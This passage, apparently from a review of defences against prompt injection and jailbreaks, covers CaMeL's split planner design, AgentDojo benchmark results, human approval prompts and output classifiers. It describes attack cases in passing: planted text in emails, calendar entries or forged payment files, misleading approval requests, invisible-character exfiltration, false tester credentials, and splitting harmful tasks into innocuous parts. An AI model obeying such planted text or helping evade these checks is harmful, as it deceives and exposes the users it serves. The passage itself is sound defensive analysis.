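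Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss from planning in advance for most requests to an email assistant, because strangers' emails shouldn't determine the assistant's steps anyway, but they did not measure this. One of their examples shows a limit of planning in advance. When a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, the plan has to include a search and a reply, and the sender decides what to ask for.

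The protection also weakens when the user does want to send something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the calendar as the source and the boss's address as the destination, so planted text in a calendar entry can't redirect the message, but it can still change its contents. A false claim that a meeting has moved, or that the boss must approve a payment, would arrive from the user's own account.

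### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines several of these ideas. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, a privileged model plans the task while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns structured data, such as the names in an email. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The program's interpreter tags every value with its origin and checks each tool call against a security policy before running it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL as a break from two and a half years of little progress.

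For the inbox summary, the program reads the emails, passes them to the quarantined model and shows the user the result. The stranger's order can't add a step to the program. If the user asks the assistant to send the notes to an address given in an email, the program does contain a sending step, but the address is tagged as untrusted, so a policy can still block the message.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, with 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which runs on a formally verified interpreter. Because they built Randori, independent replication would be valuable. The table counts only completed runs.

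| System | Model | User tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

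Separating the planner from the emails and files stopped most of the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so the plan alone blocked it. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. With only 16 tasks, the 95% intervals extend about 19 to 27 points on either side. But another system with similar policies had a similar drop, from 15 to 8 of 21 tasks completed in AgentDojo's Slack suite.

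Randori avoids much of this loss by letting the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has seen any. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. When the planner couldn't approve such uses, Randori blocked the attack, but the share of tasks it completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. Tracking where the text came from can't show whether a request is genuine when the user has said to obey whatever the file contains, and a forged invoice could also deceive a human clerk given the same instructions.

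Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a program updates a variable only if a secret condition holds, an unchanged variable reveals that the condition is false. CaMeL tags only the branch it runs, so this information can leak without a tag. CaMeL's guarantee holds only if its tracking covers every such case.

Two other studies describe practical drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that developers must document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code for results it hasn't seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the approach is workable for agents that operate a computer, but performs worse when the user doesn't describe the starting state and the planner has to allow for many possibilities. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares the design with sandboxing, which restricts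 a program's access to the rest of the system. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a legitimate message from a plausible one that leaks data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

Permissions can also be attached to the tools without a special planner. To test such a system, *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attack had already deceived the model. The attack's wording therefore has no effect, and the test measures only what the permissions stop. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restrictions lowered utility by 8.6 percentage points, even when the researchers simulated human approval for actions that needed only that approval to proceed.

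### Human approval

Most of these designs pass the difficult cases to a person. OpenAI's Atlas browser, for example, has a "Watch mode" that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as payments and messages (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Atlas also has a logged-out mode that keeps the user's passwords away from the agent, which removes the need for approval in some cases.

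An attacker who has deceived the assistant can also deceive the user who approves its actions. Suppose the stranger's email describes the outside address as the project archive. The assistant accepts this description and asks, "Send the meeting notes to the project archive?" The user now sees the same unverified claim, but from an assistant they trust. The application can make this deception harder by writing the approval request itself, with the full address, the exact contents and a note that the user has never written to this address.

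Even an accurate approval request may not show the user everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide data in invisible characters, and that reviewing a message is harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop. They expect that most users of an agent that runs system commands won't understand what they are approving, and that an attacker could easily make a harmful command look innocent.

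Frequent approval requests add to the problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about tired or overloaded reviewers, and Meta says its rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning. Both concerns are plausible, but neither group measured how often people approve a planted action. A useful experiment would mix a few attacks into a normal day's approvals and vary both the number of requests and who writes the summary.

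Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's enterprise guide notes that when a person blocks an outgoing message, the agent may have already read sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted route. Developers therefore need to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

### When the answer is the harm

All these designs restrict actions and data flows, so they do little against a jailbreak whose harm lies in the text of the answer. When someone claims to be a security tester and asks a model without tools for dangerous instructions, there is no tool call to block and no untrusted document to quarantine. The request comes from the user, whose instructions CaMeL's planner is supposed to follow, and the answer goes back to the same user.

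Context minimisation helps in a few narrow applications. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The application turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply, so the model doesn't see the persuasive text when it quotes a price. A general assistant can't work this way because it needs the user's words to answer.

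An output classifier is a separate model that checks the response before it reaches the user, and the application blocks the response if the classifier judges it harmful. Meta's Llama Guard is one publicly available example. Damianakis and Psounis describe classifier guardrails as the jailbreak counterpart of defences against injection. A persona or a false credential may persuade the main model, but a classifier that reads only the answer is not exposed to it. Instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous whoever asked for them, so the classifier does not need to know who the user claims to be.

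The classifier can still make mistakes. Attackers can ask for the answer in code, or divide a task into parts that each look harmless, as the operators of GTG-1002 did with Claude Code. Models also differ in what they classify as harmful, as the six judges in the worldview study did.

Some answers are harmful only when given to the wrong person. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a drug to prevent an overdose, and an impostor may want the same figure to cause one. An output classifier receives identical text in both cases, so it can't distinguish them any better than the model could. A hospital could distinguish them by giving its nurses accounts with permission to receive such answers and applying a less strict filter to those accounts.
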